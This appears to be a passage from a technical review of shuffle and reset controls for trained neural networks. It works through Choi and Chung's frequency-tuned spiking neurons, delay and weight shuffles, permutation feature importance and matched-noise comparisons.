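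The networks of Queant and colleagues, which learned to recognise 35 spoken words, show that this happens in practice. When a neuron with delay d emits a pulse at time t, the pulse reaches the other neurons in its layer at time t + 1 + d, counted in time steps of 5.6 milliseconds. The delays started at random values that varied widely. About half were under 8 time steps, and some were several times longer. Training adjusted both the delays and the weights in one set of networks, and only the weights in the other.

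Queant and colleagues then shuffled the delays of one layer at a time. They ranked the layer's neurons by delay, selected between a tenth and all of them, starting with either the longest or the shortest delays, and permuted the delays within that selection. They measured the drop in accuracy as a percentage of the intact network's accuracy, and averaged it over five trained networks of each kind and three permutations per network.

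In layers 1 and 2, accuracy fell substantially in both sets of networks. The delays in the fixed set were untrained, so the drop there can only come from weights that had adapted to a random assignment. Accuracy fell more in the networks with learned delays, and Queant and colleagues conclude that learning makes a network rely more strongly on its specific delays. The comparison with fixed delays supports this claim much better than a drop in the learned networks alone would.

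Part of the difference between the two sets may come from how widely the delays are spread. Training changed this spread by different amounts in different layers, and shuffling changes values more when they are widely spread. Unless the learned and fixed delays are equally spread, a steeper drop may partly reflect a larger change to the delays. The error bands also treat the 15 measurements per point as independent, although three permutations of one network give less information than three networks.

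Shuffling the shortest delays did about as much damage as shuffling the longest. More than half of the delays were under 10 steps, so exchanging the shortest ones can change each by only a few steps, at most about 50 milliseconds. The networks are evidently sensitive to small changes in short delays as well as large changes in long ones.

In layer 3, a full shuffle lowered accuracy by less than about 2%, and the learned and fixed networks behaved almost identically. Queant and colleagues also set all the connections among the layer's neurons to 0, which removes everything the delays could act on, and accuracy again fell only slightly. The small drop from shuffling is therefore probably due less to the particular delays than to how little these networks depend on recurrent connections in that layer.

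Learning the delays improved accuracy much less than the damage from shuffling might suggest. Networks with learned delays reached 82.42% accuracy on the spoken words, and those with fixed random delays reached 82.11%. The weights can work well with almost any reasonable set of delays if they are trained with it from the start, but they then depend on that set.

The most direct way to separate the two kinds of adaptation is to train a second network from the same start with its values fixed. A researcher who has only one network's checkpoints can run a test that takes less compute, keeping each unit's starting value and shuffling only the changes from training. The four units that started at 12, 18, 44 and 76 milliseconds changed by −2, +2, −4 and +4. Shuffling these changes preserves the starting assignment, so a drop in performance would suggest that the network relies on each unit having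 its own adjustment. The test would be weak here because the changes are small.

A shuffle is easiest to interpret when all units start at a common value. In Yamaguti and Nakamura's main experiment, every time constant started at 50 milliseconds. To check how far their findings depended on that choice, they trained ten more networks from a common value of 200 milliseconds and ten from values spread between 5 and 300 milliseconds, of which nine learned the task. Shuffling the time constants in the networks with a spread-out start would also disrupt whatever the weights had learned about the initial assignment.

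### Shuffling connection weights

Researchers shuffled connection weights long before they shuffled per-unit parameters such as delays or preferred frequencies. The reasoning is the same, but shuffling weights disrupts a network much more. Shuffling time constants changes only how fast each unit processes its weighted mixture of inputs, whereas shuffling weights scrambles the mixtures themselves, which hold most of what a typical network has learned. A large drop in performance is therefore expected after a weight shuffle, and it is more informative to compare different shuffles or look at what else changed.

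Laje and Buonomano (2012), in *Complexity without chaos*, used a shuffle to choose between two explanations of what training had done. They studied recurrent networks of 800 randomly connected units, whose activity is chaotic, so tiny differences grow until two runs of the same network bear no resemblance to each other. They trained the units to reproduce a two-second pattern that the network had produced without noise. Before training, nearby states moved apart at an average rate of 7.12 per second. After training, the rate was 0.05, not significantly different from zero. Training had made the pattern stable, even though every unit had a time constant of only 10 milliseconds.

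Training also raised the median weight strength from 0.136 to 0.147 and made very strong weights more common. The stability might have come from this new distribution of weights or from how they were arranged. Laje and Buonomano shuffled the trained weights among the existing connections, which kept the distribution and the wiring, and the stability disappeared. The distribution and the wiring were therefore not enough to produce it. Laje and Buonomano show this result for one trained network, run twice before the shuffle and twice after.

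Laje and Buonomano then looked for which feature of the arrangement mattered. Training had strengthened closed loops of three units, and shuffling significantly changed the distribution of loop strengths in all ten networks. Its effect on the strengths of three-unit groups that do not form loops was less consistent. They suggest that the loops may have an important role. This is a reasonable suggestion, but the shuffle also disturbed every other regularity in the weights. The loops can't be the whole explanation, because the same trained networks, with their loops intact, mostly remained chaotic in response to an input they had not been trained on.

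A shuffle that keeps all the weights can still change how active a network is. In *Training Spiking Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* (2017), a network trained on handwritten digits produced about 160 pulses for a digit and about 60 for a randomised image. Shuffling the weights within each neuron raised both counts to about 250. The network no longer distinguished digits from noise, but it was also far more active. Similarly, swapping the gains in the two-gain network leaves their average at 1.25 but raises the variance of the output from 2 to about 16.

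#### Separating weights from wiring

Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, studied neurons with dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. In animals, inputs that are often active together tend to gather on the same branch after learning. Biologists have tried to test whether these clusters matter by using a drug to block a receptor involved in forming them, but the drug also stops the branches from amplifying strong inputs. In a simulated neuron, researchers can rearrange the inputs without changing the amplification.

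The network had four output neurons, each with seven branches and 280 synapses, half excitatory and half inhibitory. It had to sort inputs into four classes that differed only in which of the 200 input channels were correlated with each other. Training could change the strengths of synapses and move them between branches, and clusters of correlated inputs formed on the outermost branches. Jones and colleagues then shuffled either the weights or the connection mask, which records the branches each input connects to. They did this separately for excitatory and inhibitory synapses, five times for each of 40 trained networks.

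Shuffling the excitatory mask reduced accuracy to roughly 35%, about the level of a linear classifier, while shuffling the excitatory weights lowered it less. Shuffling the inhibitory weights did more damage than shuffling the excitatory weights, and shuffling the inhibitory mask reduced accuracy to chance, which is 25% with four classes. Accuracy therefore depended more on where the synapses were than on how strong they were, and more on the arrangement of inhibition than on that of excitation.

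These results do not show that the clusters caused the good performance. Jones and colleagues write that "the shuffle does not change only" the clusters, and that it fails to separate their contribution from that of the other learned connectivity. Their measurements suggest that the match between excitation and inhibition may also have mattered. On the outermost branches, inhibition closely followed excitation for the classes that a neuron should ignore, and so cancelled it. The match was looser for the class that the neuron should detect, so some excitation got through. Shuffling the inhibitory synapses destroys both this match and the inhibitory clusters, and either loss could explain the fall to chance. A shuffle that breaks up the clusters but keeps excitation and inhibition matched on each branch would separate the two explanations. Jones and colleagues nevertheless say in their discussion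 that they demonstrated that clusters support the computation, which the shuffle cannot establish.

Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, applied shuffles to the wiring diagram of a real animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*. They used its 297 neurons and 3,604 connections as a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal weights stay fixed while only a readout of its activity learns. They compared the original network with three altered versions:

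- A weight shuffle moved the signed weights among the existing connections.
- A connection shuffle exchanged the endpoints of pairs of connections. Every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections, but only about 5% of the original connections survived.
- A combined shuffle changed the connections and then moved the weights among them.

All three shuffles improved average performance on measures such as how well the readout could reconstruct past inputs. They also made performance depend more on the researchers' settings, such as the strength of the input. Churchland and colleagues averaged performance over 96 combinations of settings in each of 200 trials.

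The shuffled networks also had stronger weights, so the result does not show that the worm's arrangement is bad for computation. Before each test, Churchland and colleagues rescaled the weights so that every network had the same spectral radius, which is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the weight matrix and a rough measure of how strongly activity feeds back on itself. Shuffling keeps every weight but can change the spectral radius. For example, two separate loops of two units each, one with both weights at 4 and the other with both at 1, have a spectral radius of 4. If a shuffle gives each loop one weight of 4 and one of 1, the radius falls to 2. Rescaling both versions to a radius of 1 divides the original weights by 4 but the shuffled weights by only 2, so the shuffled network ends up with weights twice as large overall.

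In the worm network, all three shuffles lowered the spectral radius, so rescaling left the shuffled weights larger than the originals. In a version where all weights were +1 or −1, shuffling the signs or the connections raised the radius, and performance fell. Churchland and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the rescaling. The connection shuffle also joins a group of neurons from the worm's throat to the rest of the network, from which they were originally disconnected.

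The experiment also differs from a shuffle control in frozen evaluation. Nobody trained the worm's internal weights on these tasks, and each shuffled network got a newly trained readout for the memory tests. Its performance therefore shows how useful the new arrangement is to a readout trained on it. If Churchland and colleagues had kept the original network's readout, which was trained on the original arrangement, the shuffled networks would probably have done much worse.

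## A full case: resetting and shuffling the preferred frequencies of spiking neurons

Choi and Chung studied FiTS, a spiking neuron with a trainable preferred frequency. They ran a reset and a shuffle on the same trained networks, and also trained comparison networks whose per-unit parameters stayed at their starting values. We can therefore directly compare how much a finished network relies on a parameter with how much learning that parameter helps.

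### A neuron that responds most to one frequency

Researchers call the leaky spiking neuron from the first section the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. They call its state the membrane potential and its pulses spikes. Baronig, Ferrand and colleagues (2024) show in *Advancing Spatio-Temporal Processing in Spiking Neural Networks through Adaptation* that this neuron's potential keeps rising as input spikes become more frequent, so the neuron cannot respond most strongly to a frequency in the middle of the range.

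A second variable, the adaptation current, makes this possible. It builds up while the potential is high and, after a delay, pushes the potential back down. If the input varies slowly, the current keeps up and cancels most of the variation. If the input varies very quickly, the leaky potential averages it out. At some frequency in between, the delayed push arrives when the input is already falling, so the two reinforce each other and the potential swings furthest. Baronig and colleagues simulated a neuron with an intrinsic frequency of about 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Three input spikes at 60 Hz moved its potential more than three at 100 Hz.

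Below the threshold, the FiTS neuron follows two equations:

dV/dt = −μV − ηa + I

da/dt = γV − ρa

Here V is the membrane potential, a is the adaptation current and I is the input. The leak rates μ and ρ are fixed, and in the speech task below they are 25 and 5 per second, giving time constants of 40 and 200 milliseconds. The coefficients η and γ set how strongly V and a affect each other, and the preferred frequency depends on them only through their product κ = ηγ.

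For an input that rises and falls f times per second, let Ω = 2πf. The swing in V, relative to the size of the input, is the square root of

(ρ² + Ω²) / [(μρ + κ − Ω²)² + (μ + ρ)²Ω²]

If κ is 0, the neuron is an ordinary leaky one and responds most to constant input. If κ is large enough, the response peaks at a frequency above zero. Choi and Chung solve for the κ that puts the peak at a chosen frequency f*:

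κ = √[ρ²(ρ + μ)² + (Ω*² + ρ²)²] − ρ(ρ + μ), with Ω* = 2πf*

They then train f* and calculate κ from it, which also lets them choose the starting frequencies directly. Choosing κ by hand would be awkward because a preferred frequency of 1 Hz corresponds to a κ of about 13, and one of 50 Hz to about 98,600. In the speech networks, the starting frequencies are spread evenly on a log scale from 1 to 50 Hz, so about as many neurons start between 1 and 7 Hz as between 7 and 50 Hz, since both ranges span a roughly sevenfold increase.

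### The task and the two controls

The networks learned to classify the 35 spoken words in the Spiking Speech Commands dataset, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 2.9%. *The Heidelberg spiking datasets for the systematic evaluation of spiking neural networks* (2019) describes how the sound recordings were converted into spikes. A network must use spike timing to reach high accuracy on this dataset, which makes it a natural place to look for an effect of frequency tuning.

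The networks have two hidden layers and no recurrent connections or delays, so they can carry information from one moment to the next only through each neuron's own dynamics. The recurrent networks in the first section, by contrast, could use connections among units in place of separate time constants.

Choi and Chung tested five independently trained networks at each of four widths, from 64 to 512 neurons per layer. They left out the timing filter that the complete FiTS neuron has. They either reset all of a network's preferred frequencies together or shuffled them within each layer, then measured accuracy in frozen evaluation. All figures are percentages, and drops are in percentage points.

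| Neurons per layer | Intact | After reset | Drop | After shuffle | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 71.72 ± 0.12 | 20.95 ± 6.80 | 50.78 ± 6.78 | 3.69 ± 1.13 | 68.03 ± 1.12 |
| 128 | 74.94 ± 0.16 | 44.39 ± 7.46 | 30.55 ± 7.51 | 3.49 ± 1.12 | 71.45 ± 1.10 |
| 256 | 76.81 ± 0.08 | 69.86 ± 0.72 | 6.95 ± 0.74 | 4.20 ± 0.48 | 72.61 ± 0.44 |
| 512 | 77.78 ± 0.15 | 73.43 ± 0.49 | 4.34 ± 0.43 | 3.59 ± 0.34 | 74.19 ± 0.30 |

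Choi and Chung conclude that the trained networks use the learned frequencies and that narrower networks are more sensitive to the reset. They add that both the learned distribution and the assignment of frequencies to neurons are "coupled to the learned feedforward weights and the resulting spiking computation".

The part about assignment is well supported, because the networks do little better than guessing after a shuffle. The evidence about the distribution is less direct. A shuffle doesn't change the distribution, so only the reset provides evidence about it, and the reset also changes each neuron's own value.

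The reset results also vary much more among the narrow networks. At widths 64 and 128, the drop varied by about 7 points from one network to another. The 20-point difference between the two widths is still much larger than that variation.

### A drop of 51 points and a benefit of 2

The same paper compares networks that learned their frequencies with networks that kept their initial log-spaced frequencies while the weights trained. It also includes networks of ordinary leaky neurons.

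| Neurons per layer | Ordinary leaky neurons | Frequencies fixed | Frequencies learned | Benefit of learning | Drop after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 60.91 | 69.46 | 71.72 | 2.26 | 50.78 |
| 128 | 65.91 | 73.75 | 74.94 | 1.19 | 30.55 |
| 256 | 68.52 | 76.15 | 76.81 | 0.66 | 6.95 |
| 512 | 69.17 | 77.13 | 77.78 | 0.65 | 4.34 |

At width 64, resetting the frequencies lowers accuracy more than 20 times as much as learning them raised it. Networks that never learned the frequencies come within 2.3 points of the accuracy of networks that did, so the large drop after a reset does not show that a network needs learned frequencies to perform the task well.

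The fixed-frequency networks also show where the drop comes from. A network after a reset has the same log-scale range of frequencies as a network that never changed them, and the main difference is in the weights. At width 64, accuracy is 69.46% if the weights trained with those frequencies throughout and 20.95% if they trained while the frequencies moved. The drop therefore splits into two parts:

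50.8 = 2.3 (benefit of learning) + 48.5 (mismatch between weights and frequencies)

At width 512, the same calculation splits the drop of 4.3 into 0.6 and 3.7, where 3.7 is due to the mismatch. Across the four widths, the mismatch accounts for 85% to 96% of the drop, so most of the drop comes from co-adaptation, as in the two-gain network.

Suppose a neuron starts at 10 Hz and training moves it to 8 Hz. Its output weights adapt to spikes that indicate an 8 Hz rhythm. When the reset returns the neuron to 10 Hz, it spikes at different times and for different sounds, but the weights on those spikes stay the same. The reset also returns the neurons in the next layer to their old frequencies, so they process a distorted input with the wrong tuning.

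Sometimes even retraining cannot restore such a fit. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) froze the lower layers of trained image classifiers and trained new upper layers on the same task. Accuracy fell for some choices of where to divide the network, because the upper layers could not relearn the fit on their own.

Most of the advantage of FiTS over ordinary leaky neurons comes from the starting frequencies rather than learning. Fixed frequencies raise accuracy by 8.6 points at width 64 and 8.0 points at width 512. Learning adds a little more on other tasks too, with gains of 1.7 to 2.6 points on spoken digits and 0.8 to 4.9 points on a version of the speech commands that uses ordinary sound features instead of spikes.

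Networks with extra parameters can also outperform networks without them, even if they don't rely on those parameters once trained. *Evolved Spiking Neural Networks for EEG Seizure Detection* (2026) describes networks, produced by an evolutionary search, that detect epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity. In some networks, neurons had their own calcium parameters, while others had adjustable delays. Shuffling the calcium parameters among neurons, or removing the calcium current entirely, left the detection score identical in all 20 runs. Shuffling the delays or setting them all to 1 changed the score by less than 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even with the calcium or the delays removed, both kinds of network outscored the baseline networks, which had neither. Perhaps the extra parameters helped the search find better weights and then became unnecessary, but the shuffles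 can't confirm this.

### How far the shuffle moves the frequencies

The shuffle probably does more damage than the reset because it moves the frequencies much further. On a log scale, the distance between two frequencies is the logarithm of their ratio. If values spread evenly over a scale of length L, two of them chosen at random are L/3 apart on average. For 1 to 50 Hz,

average distance = ln(50) / 3 = 3.91 / 3 = 1.30

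which corresponds to a factor of e^1.30, or about 3.7. A typical move would take a neuron from 10 Hz to either 2.7 or 37 Hz. About two-thirds of the neurons would move by at least a factor of 2, and a sixth by at least a factor of 10.

Moves of this size almost completely change what a neuron responds to. According to the response formula above, a 10 Hz input drives a neuron tuned to 10 Hz about 26 times as strongly as one tuned to 37 Hz. A neuron that has moved only from 10 to 11 Hz still gives 91% of its original response to that input.

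The factor of 3.7 is an estimate from the starting scale, but the shuffle permutes the learned values. If training had narrowed the range, the factor would be smaller, but not by much. For frequencies spread evenly from 1 to 25 Hz, it would be 2.9.

The further training moved the frequencies, the further the reset moves them back. Choi and Chung plot the learned shifts across 20 training runs, and the second layer moved towards lower frequencies more strongly than the first. These runs used the version of the speech commands with ordinary sound features, where the frequencies started between 1 and 30 Hz. The paper describes the direction of the shifts but not their size, so readers cannot confirm from the description that the reset moved the frequencies less than the shuffle in the networks that underwent both.

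The results at large widths do suggest it. At width 512, the networks still reach 73% accuracy after a reset, which would be hard to explain if the reset had moved the frequencies by a factor of 3.7 without regard to the weights. The argument is much weaker at width 64, where the reset also destroys most of the accuracy. Anyone with the checkpoints could settle this by averaging |ln(learned frequency / starting frequency)| over the neurons and comparing the result with 1.30.

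Because the frequencies were already spread out at the start, the shuffle also cannot isolate the effect of training. Choi and Chung shuffled frequencies only in networks that had learned them. Shuffling fixed frequencies would probably do great damage too, as it did when Queant and colleagues shuffled fixed delays.

In some networks, the assignment matters even if no weights have adapted to it. Abulikemu and colleagues took recurrent networks with fixed random connections and assigned the same set of time constants to the units in different ways. Giving the longest time constants to the units with the most connections produced a wider range of timescales in the network's activity than the opposite arrangement. The effect was larger in networks where a few units had very many connections.

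In a fully connected network without recurrent connections, the neurons in a layer are interchangeable before training because their weights are random, so shuffling their frequencies would make no difference on average. The collapse after training must therefore come from weights that adapted to particular frequencies, whether or not those frequencies also changed.

### Why width might protect against the reset only

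The reset removes 74% of the accuracy above chance at width 64 but only 6% at width 512. The shuffle removes 98% or 99% at every width. The drop after the shuffle grows from 68 to 74 points, but only because the wider networks are more accurate before it.

Accuracy close to chance cannot fall much further, so the shuffle results would not reveal a modest protective effect of width, though a milder shuffle might. Choi and Chung do not test why width matters, so the explanations below are conjectures.

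Wide networks may move their frequencies less during training. If 64 neurons start at evenly spaced points on the log scale, neighbours differ by about 6%. With 512 neurons, they differ by less than 1%, so a wide layer already has a neuron close to any useful frequency, and training needs to adjust it less. This fits the finding that learning the frequencies helps less at large widths. It would also explain why width affects the two controls differently. A reset moves the frequencies back only as far as training moved them, whereas a shuffle moves them by a factor of about 3.7 at any width.

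Research on "lazy training" gives this idea some support. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) uses the term for training in which the parameters hardly move and the network behaves like its linear approximation around their starting values. *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) reports that training became lazier as width increased in two-layer networks with a standard initialisation. But *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* attributes the effect more to the scaling of the network's output than to the network's size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise describes wide networks whose internal features change substantially under a different scaling, so width alone does not guarantee small movements.

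Distance may not fully explain tolerance of a reset either. In the digit networks of Zhang and colleagues, this tolerance also grew with width but did not clearly vary with distance.

Averaging across neurons could also help. Suppose each neuron's output after a control is a fraction c of its old output plus an independent error. When the next layer adds up n outputs, the surviving signal grows in proportion to n, but the combined error grows only in proportion to √n. Going from 64 to 512 neurons would therefore improve the ratio of signal to error by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This is useful after a small reset, when c is close to 1, but after a shuffle c may be close to 0, leaving almost no signal to recover. The errors would also not be independent if the reset moved most of a layer's preferred frequencies in the same direction.

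The training settings offer a less interesting explanation. Choi and Chung selected a learning rate and a dropout probability for each width. Dropout switches off neurons at random during training, and *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization* (2019) describes it as a method for discouraging co-adaptation. The settings for networks without the timing filter were:

| Neurons per layer | Learning rate | Dropout probability | Drop after reset |
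|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0020 | 0.30 | 50.78 |
| 128 | 0.0015 | 0.30 | 30.55 |
| 256 | 0.0006 | 0.45 | 6.95 |
| 512 | 0.0006 | 0.55 | 4.34 |

Between widths 128 and 256, the drop shrinks to less than a quarter, but the learning rate also falls by more than half and dropout rises from 0.30 to 0.45. A lower learning rate could keep the frequencies closer to their starting values, and more dropout could make the weights less dependent on any particular neuron. Some of the apparent effect of width may therefore come from these settings. However, the drop also shrinks by 20 points between widths 64 and 128, where dropout stays the same and the learning rate changes only a little.

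### Checking the neurons' actual preferences

Both controls change a number called the preferred frequency, and how to interpret the results depends on whether neurons respond most to that frequency. They may not, because Choi and Chung's formula for κ assumes continuous time, while the simulated neuron updates in steps of 4 milliseconds.

To check this, they took a network trained on spoken digits, varied the frequency of each neuron's input and found the frequency to which the neuron responded most. This frequency differed from the nominal value by 0.76 Hz on average and by 7.4 Hz at most, with the largest errors at high frequencies. A second formula, which takes the time steps into account, reduced the average error to 0.002 Hz. According to this formula, a neuron set to 10 Hz responds most to about 10.3 Hz, and one set to 50 Hz responds most to about 56 Hz.

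These errors are small compared with the typical change the shuffle makes to a neuron's preferred frequency, so changing the frequency parameter changes the neuron's tuning. The drops in accuracy alone could not establish this. But changing the parameter also changes how strongly the neuron responds to steady input, and probably how often it spikes, so separating the role of frequency from general disruption requires further controls.

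The check covers only the membrane potential below the threshold, but the next layer receives spikes. In their review of real neurons, *Oscillations and Spike Entrainment*, Wilson, Higgs and colleagues (2018) point out that a preference below the threshold may not carry over to the spikes, because spiking triggers other currents that can override it. FiTS neurons have no such currents, only a threshold and a reset of the potential after each spike. Wilson and colleagues note that in models of this kind the preference still influences the spikes, at least when the neuron fires more slowly than its preferred frequency.

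*Oscillations emerging from noise-driven steady state in networks with electrical synapses*, a simulation study of a similar neuron, reports that the preferred frequency of the firing rate closely followed the preferred frequency below the threshold, except in neurons whose settings only just allowed one. In FiTS, these would be the neurons tuned to the lowest frequencies. So the nominal frequency is probably a good guide to what most FiTS neurons pass on, but a similar frequency sweep that records spikes would test this more directly.

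Frequency tuning can also be tested by changing the input instead of the neurons. Playing a recording faster speeds up all its rhythms, so they no longer match the neurons' preferred frequencies. *Beyond Low-Pass Dynamics* (2026) applies this test to spiking reservoirs. On handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time, the accuracy of reservoirs with frequency-tuned neurons fell almost to chance at every change of speed, while reservoirs of ordinary leaky neurons lost less accuracy. On a set of engine recordings, both kinds of reservoir lost about the same amount. Frequency-tuned neurons can therefore make a network very sensitive to a mismatch with its input, but how sensitive depends on the task.

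## Telling a specific effect from general damage

Almost any large change to a trained network lowers its performance. Training fits each layer to the activity it receives from the previous layer. If a shuffle gives the first layer's units the wrong time constants, their signals reach the second layer at different times, with different strengths and in unfamiliar combinations. The second layer's weights were not trained on such patterns, so its response is more or less arbitrary, and the third layer's input is even less like what it received in training. Random errors of the same size in the time constants might have done just as much harm.

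A drop in performance after a shuffle is enough to show that the network relies on the parameters its neurons have learned. It isn't enough to show something more specific, such as that the network works by matching fast units to fast signals. To show that, a researcher has to compare the shuffle with other changes that do similar damage for other reasons.

### The same problem with shuffled inputs

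Statisticians use a similar shuffle test to measure how much a model uses one of its input features. They shuffle that feature's values among the examples, leave the model unchanged and measure the increase in error. Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that this test misleads when features depend on one another, because the shuffled data contain combinations that never occur in the training data. If the inputs include sex and pregnancy, half of the people recorded as pregnant in the shuffled data may be men. The model has to extrapolate to these cases, and its errors on them count towards the feature's importance. The journal version of the paper is *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021).

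In their main simulation, the target was a weighted sum of ten features, so the correct ranking was known. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five were strongly correlated with each other. Shuffling made random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks appear to use the correlated pair more than the other three, and often more than a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models trained on the same data gave the correct ranking. For a linear model, shuffling a feature raises the mean squared error by about

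(weight of the feature)² · 2 · (variance of the feature)

As before, the average squared distance that a shuffle moves a value is twice the variance, so the damage depends only on how sensitive the model is and how far the values move. Extrapolation distorts the result only in more flexible models.

The argument applies only partly to parameters. A trained network is a flexible model whose time constants depend on its weights, so a shuffle creates pairings that training would not have produced. But a parameter shuffle leaves the inputs ordinary, and the unfamiliar patterns arise inside the network. Hooker and Mentch also have a different aim. They want to know which features matter to the outcome, and extrapolation gives them a wrong answer. A parameter shuffle measures how the network performs with other values, and the drop in performance is a correct measurement of that. Problems arise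 when a researcher treats the drop as evidence for a mechanism.

Hooker and Mentch recommend two kinds of remedy, which are not equally suited to shuffling a network's learned parameters. One is to draw new values of a feature that are plausible given the other features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predict the feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and add them back, so that each new value stays near its prediction. Learning how the features are related requires many examples. A layer of 100 units has only 100 time constants, each with a hundred or more weights, which is very little data for learning which time constants suit which weights.

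The other remedy is to train a new model without the feature, or with a shuffled version of it. The equivalent for neuron parameters is matched retraining, which tests whether a network needs the learned parameters, not whether the trained network relies on them. In the simulations, retraining gave correlated features less importance than their weights would suggest, because each could partly substitute for the other. Similarly, a network retrained without learned gains can use its weights to compensate.

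### Unusual activity does not settle the matter

One might try to identify general damage by checking whether the altered network's activity looks abnormal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines abnormal activity in experiments where researchers change a network's internal activity directly, for example by copying part of it from one input to another. Suppose the joint activity of two units always stays within a circle of radius 1, and one input produces (1, 0) while another produces (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value from the first input to the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so the pair never occurs naturally even though each value is normal on its own.

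Grant and colleagues found that all three of the common methods they measured produced activity outside its natural distribution. They do not consider this harmful in itself, since the difference may not affect later layers, and they stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Likewise, abnormal activity after a shuffle counts against a claim about how the network normally uses its time constants, but not against the claim that it relies on them.

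The amount of abnormality is also a poor guide. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, so they knew which interventions produced the expected answer by an unnatural route. They then tested whether two measures of distance from natural activity could identify these interventions. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The interventions that worked by the unnatural route were, if anything, closer to natural activity than the others.

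Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream, in which they forced every later neuron to stay within its normal range and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it was only 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal.

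The same operation could help explain the effect of shuffles. If accuracy recovered when later units were held within their normal ranges, extreme activity would have caused much of the drop. This is only a proposal, and a lack of recovery would be hard to interpret, because unusual combinations of values within those ranges could still lower accuracy.

### Noise that moves the values equally far

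A more direct comparison is to add random noise that moves the parameters as far as the shuffle does:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ + D · zᵢ, with D² = average of (p_π(i) − pᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the learned value of unit i, π(i) is the unit whose value unit i receives in the shuffle, and zᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. If noise lowers performance as much as the shuffle does, the network's sensitivity to changes of that size is enough to explain the drop.

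In the two-gain network, swapping the gains moves each by 1.5 and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 9.5625. Noise with D = 1.5 raises it, on average, to (0.5² + 2²) · 1.5², which is also 9.5625. A reset moves the gains by 1 and 0.5, a root-mean-square distance of 0.79, and raises the error to 1.25, while noise of that size raises it to 2.66. The network relies on its gains, but resetting them does less harm than random noise of the same size does on average.

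*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) gives an example for connection weights. Researchers took a pruned image classifier after 500 or 2,000 training steps, altered its weights and then continued training. When they shuffled the weights within layers, the network did no better than if it had started from its original random weights. Shuffling within individual filters did slightly less harm, but it also moved the weights less (0.092, compared with 0.143 for shuffling within layers).

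The researchers also added random noise of various sizes. Across all their alterations, the size of the change correlated with final accuracy at −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000, so it accounted for about half of the variation. The main exceptions were networks that combined the signs of the weights from one moment of training with their magnitudes from another, where changes of similar size had considerably different effects. Size is therefore a serious rival explanation, but not a complete one. Because training continued after each change, final accuracy reflects the networks' ability to recover and learn. Size might matter more or less if the networks were frozen and evaluated without further training.

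#### A worked example with preferred frequencies

The preferred frequencies in Choi and Chung's speech networks started evenly spread on a log scale from 1 to 50 Hz. Using that range as a stand-in for the learned values, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The scale has a length of ln(50) = 3.91.
2. Values spread evenly over it have a variance of 3.91² / 12 = 1.28 and a standard deviation of 1.13.
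3. A shuffle moves them by a root-mean-square distance of √(2 · 1.28) = 1.60, which is a factor of about 4.9.
4. The matched noise therefore multiplies each frequency by e^(1.60 · z), with a new normally distributed z for each neuron.

About two-thirds of the time, a neuron at 10 Hz ends up between 2 and 49 Hz, a factor of 4.9 in either direction. This is larger than the average factor of 3.7 in the previous section because squaring gives more weight to large moves.

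The noise and the shuffle differ even when matched for distance. The noise increases the standard deviation of the log frequencies from 1.13 to 1.96, while the shuffle leaves it unchanged. After the noise is added, about a third of the neurons are outside the original frequency range, and about 7% have nominal frequencies above 125 Hz, the highest that a simulation with 4-millisecond steps can represent. This could make the noise more harmful than the shuffle. But the noise also preserves some of the original order, with a correlation of 0.58 between old and new values, which could make it less harmful.

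A researcher can keep the spread constant by pulling each log frequency xᵢ towards the layer's mean x̄ before adding noise:

x′ᵢ = x̄ + r · (xᵢ − x̄) + √(1 − r²) · σ · zᵢ

where σ is the standard deviation. The typical distance moved is then σ · √(2(1 − r)). To match a full shuffle, r has to be 0, which replaces every value with an independent random draw. In a large layer that is nearly the same operation as the shuffle, so comparing the two would reveal little.

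The method is more useful for smaller changes. If a reset moves the frequencies by 0.3 on the log scale, a factor of 1.35, the matching noise has r = 0.965. A larger drop after the reset than after the noise would suggest that the learned shifts matter more than arbitrary changes of the same size. However, a reset may move most neurons in the same direction, whereas independent errors partly cancel. Adding the reset's average shift to the noise would make the comparison fairer.

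### Six other comparisons

Each of the changes below tests a different explanation for the drop. In the formulas, sᵢ is the starting value of unit i.

| Comparison | New value of unit i | Explanation it tests | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer mean | Average of all pᵢ | The harm comes from giving units extreme wrong values | Matrices in graph networks |
| Similar values only | p_π(i), with π confined to groups of similar values | Only large mismatches do harm | Weights with the same sign |
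| Learned shifts only | sᵢ + (p_π(i) − s_π(i)) | The weights have adapted only to the starting assignment | None (proposal) |
| Values that never trained | s_π(i), in a network that kept sᵢ throughout | Weights adapt to any fixed assignment | Delays, by Queant and colleagues |
| Other parameters | pᵢ, while randomly chosen other parameters move equally far | Any parameters would give the same drop | Partly, by Liao and colleagues |
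| New normalisation statistics | p_π(i), with means and variances measured again | The signals have the wrong average level or strength | None (proposal) |

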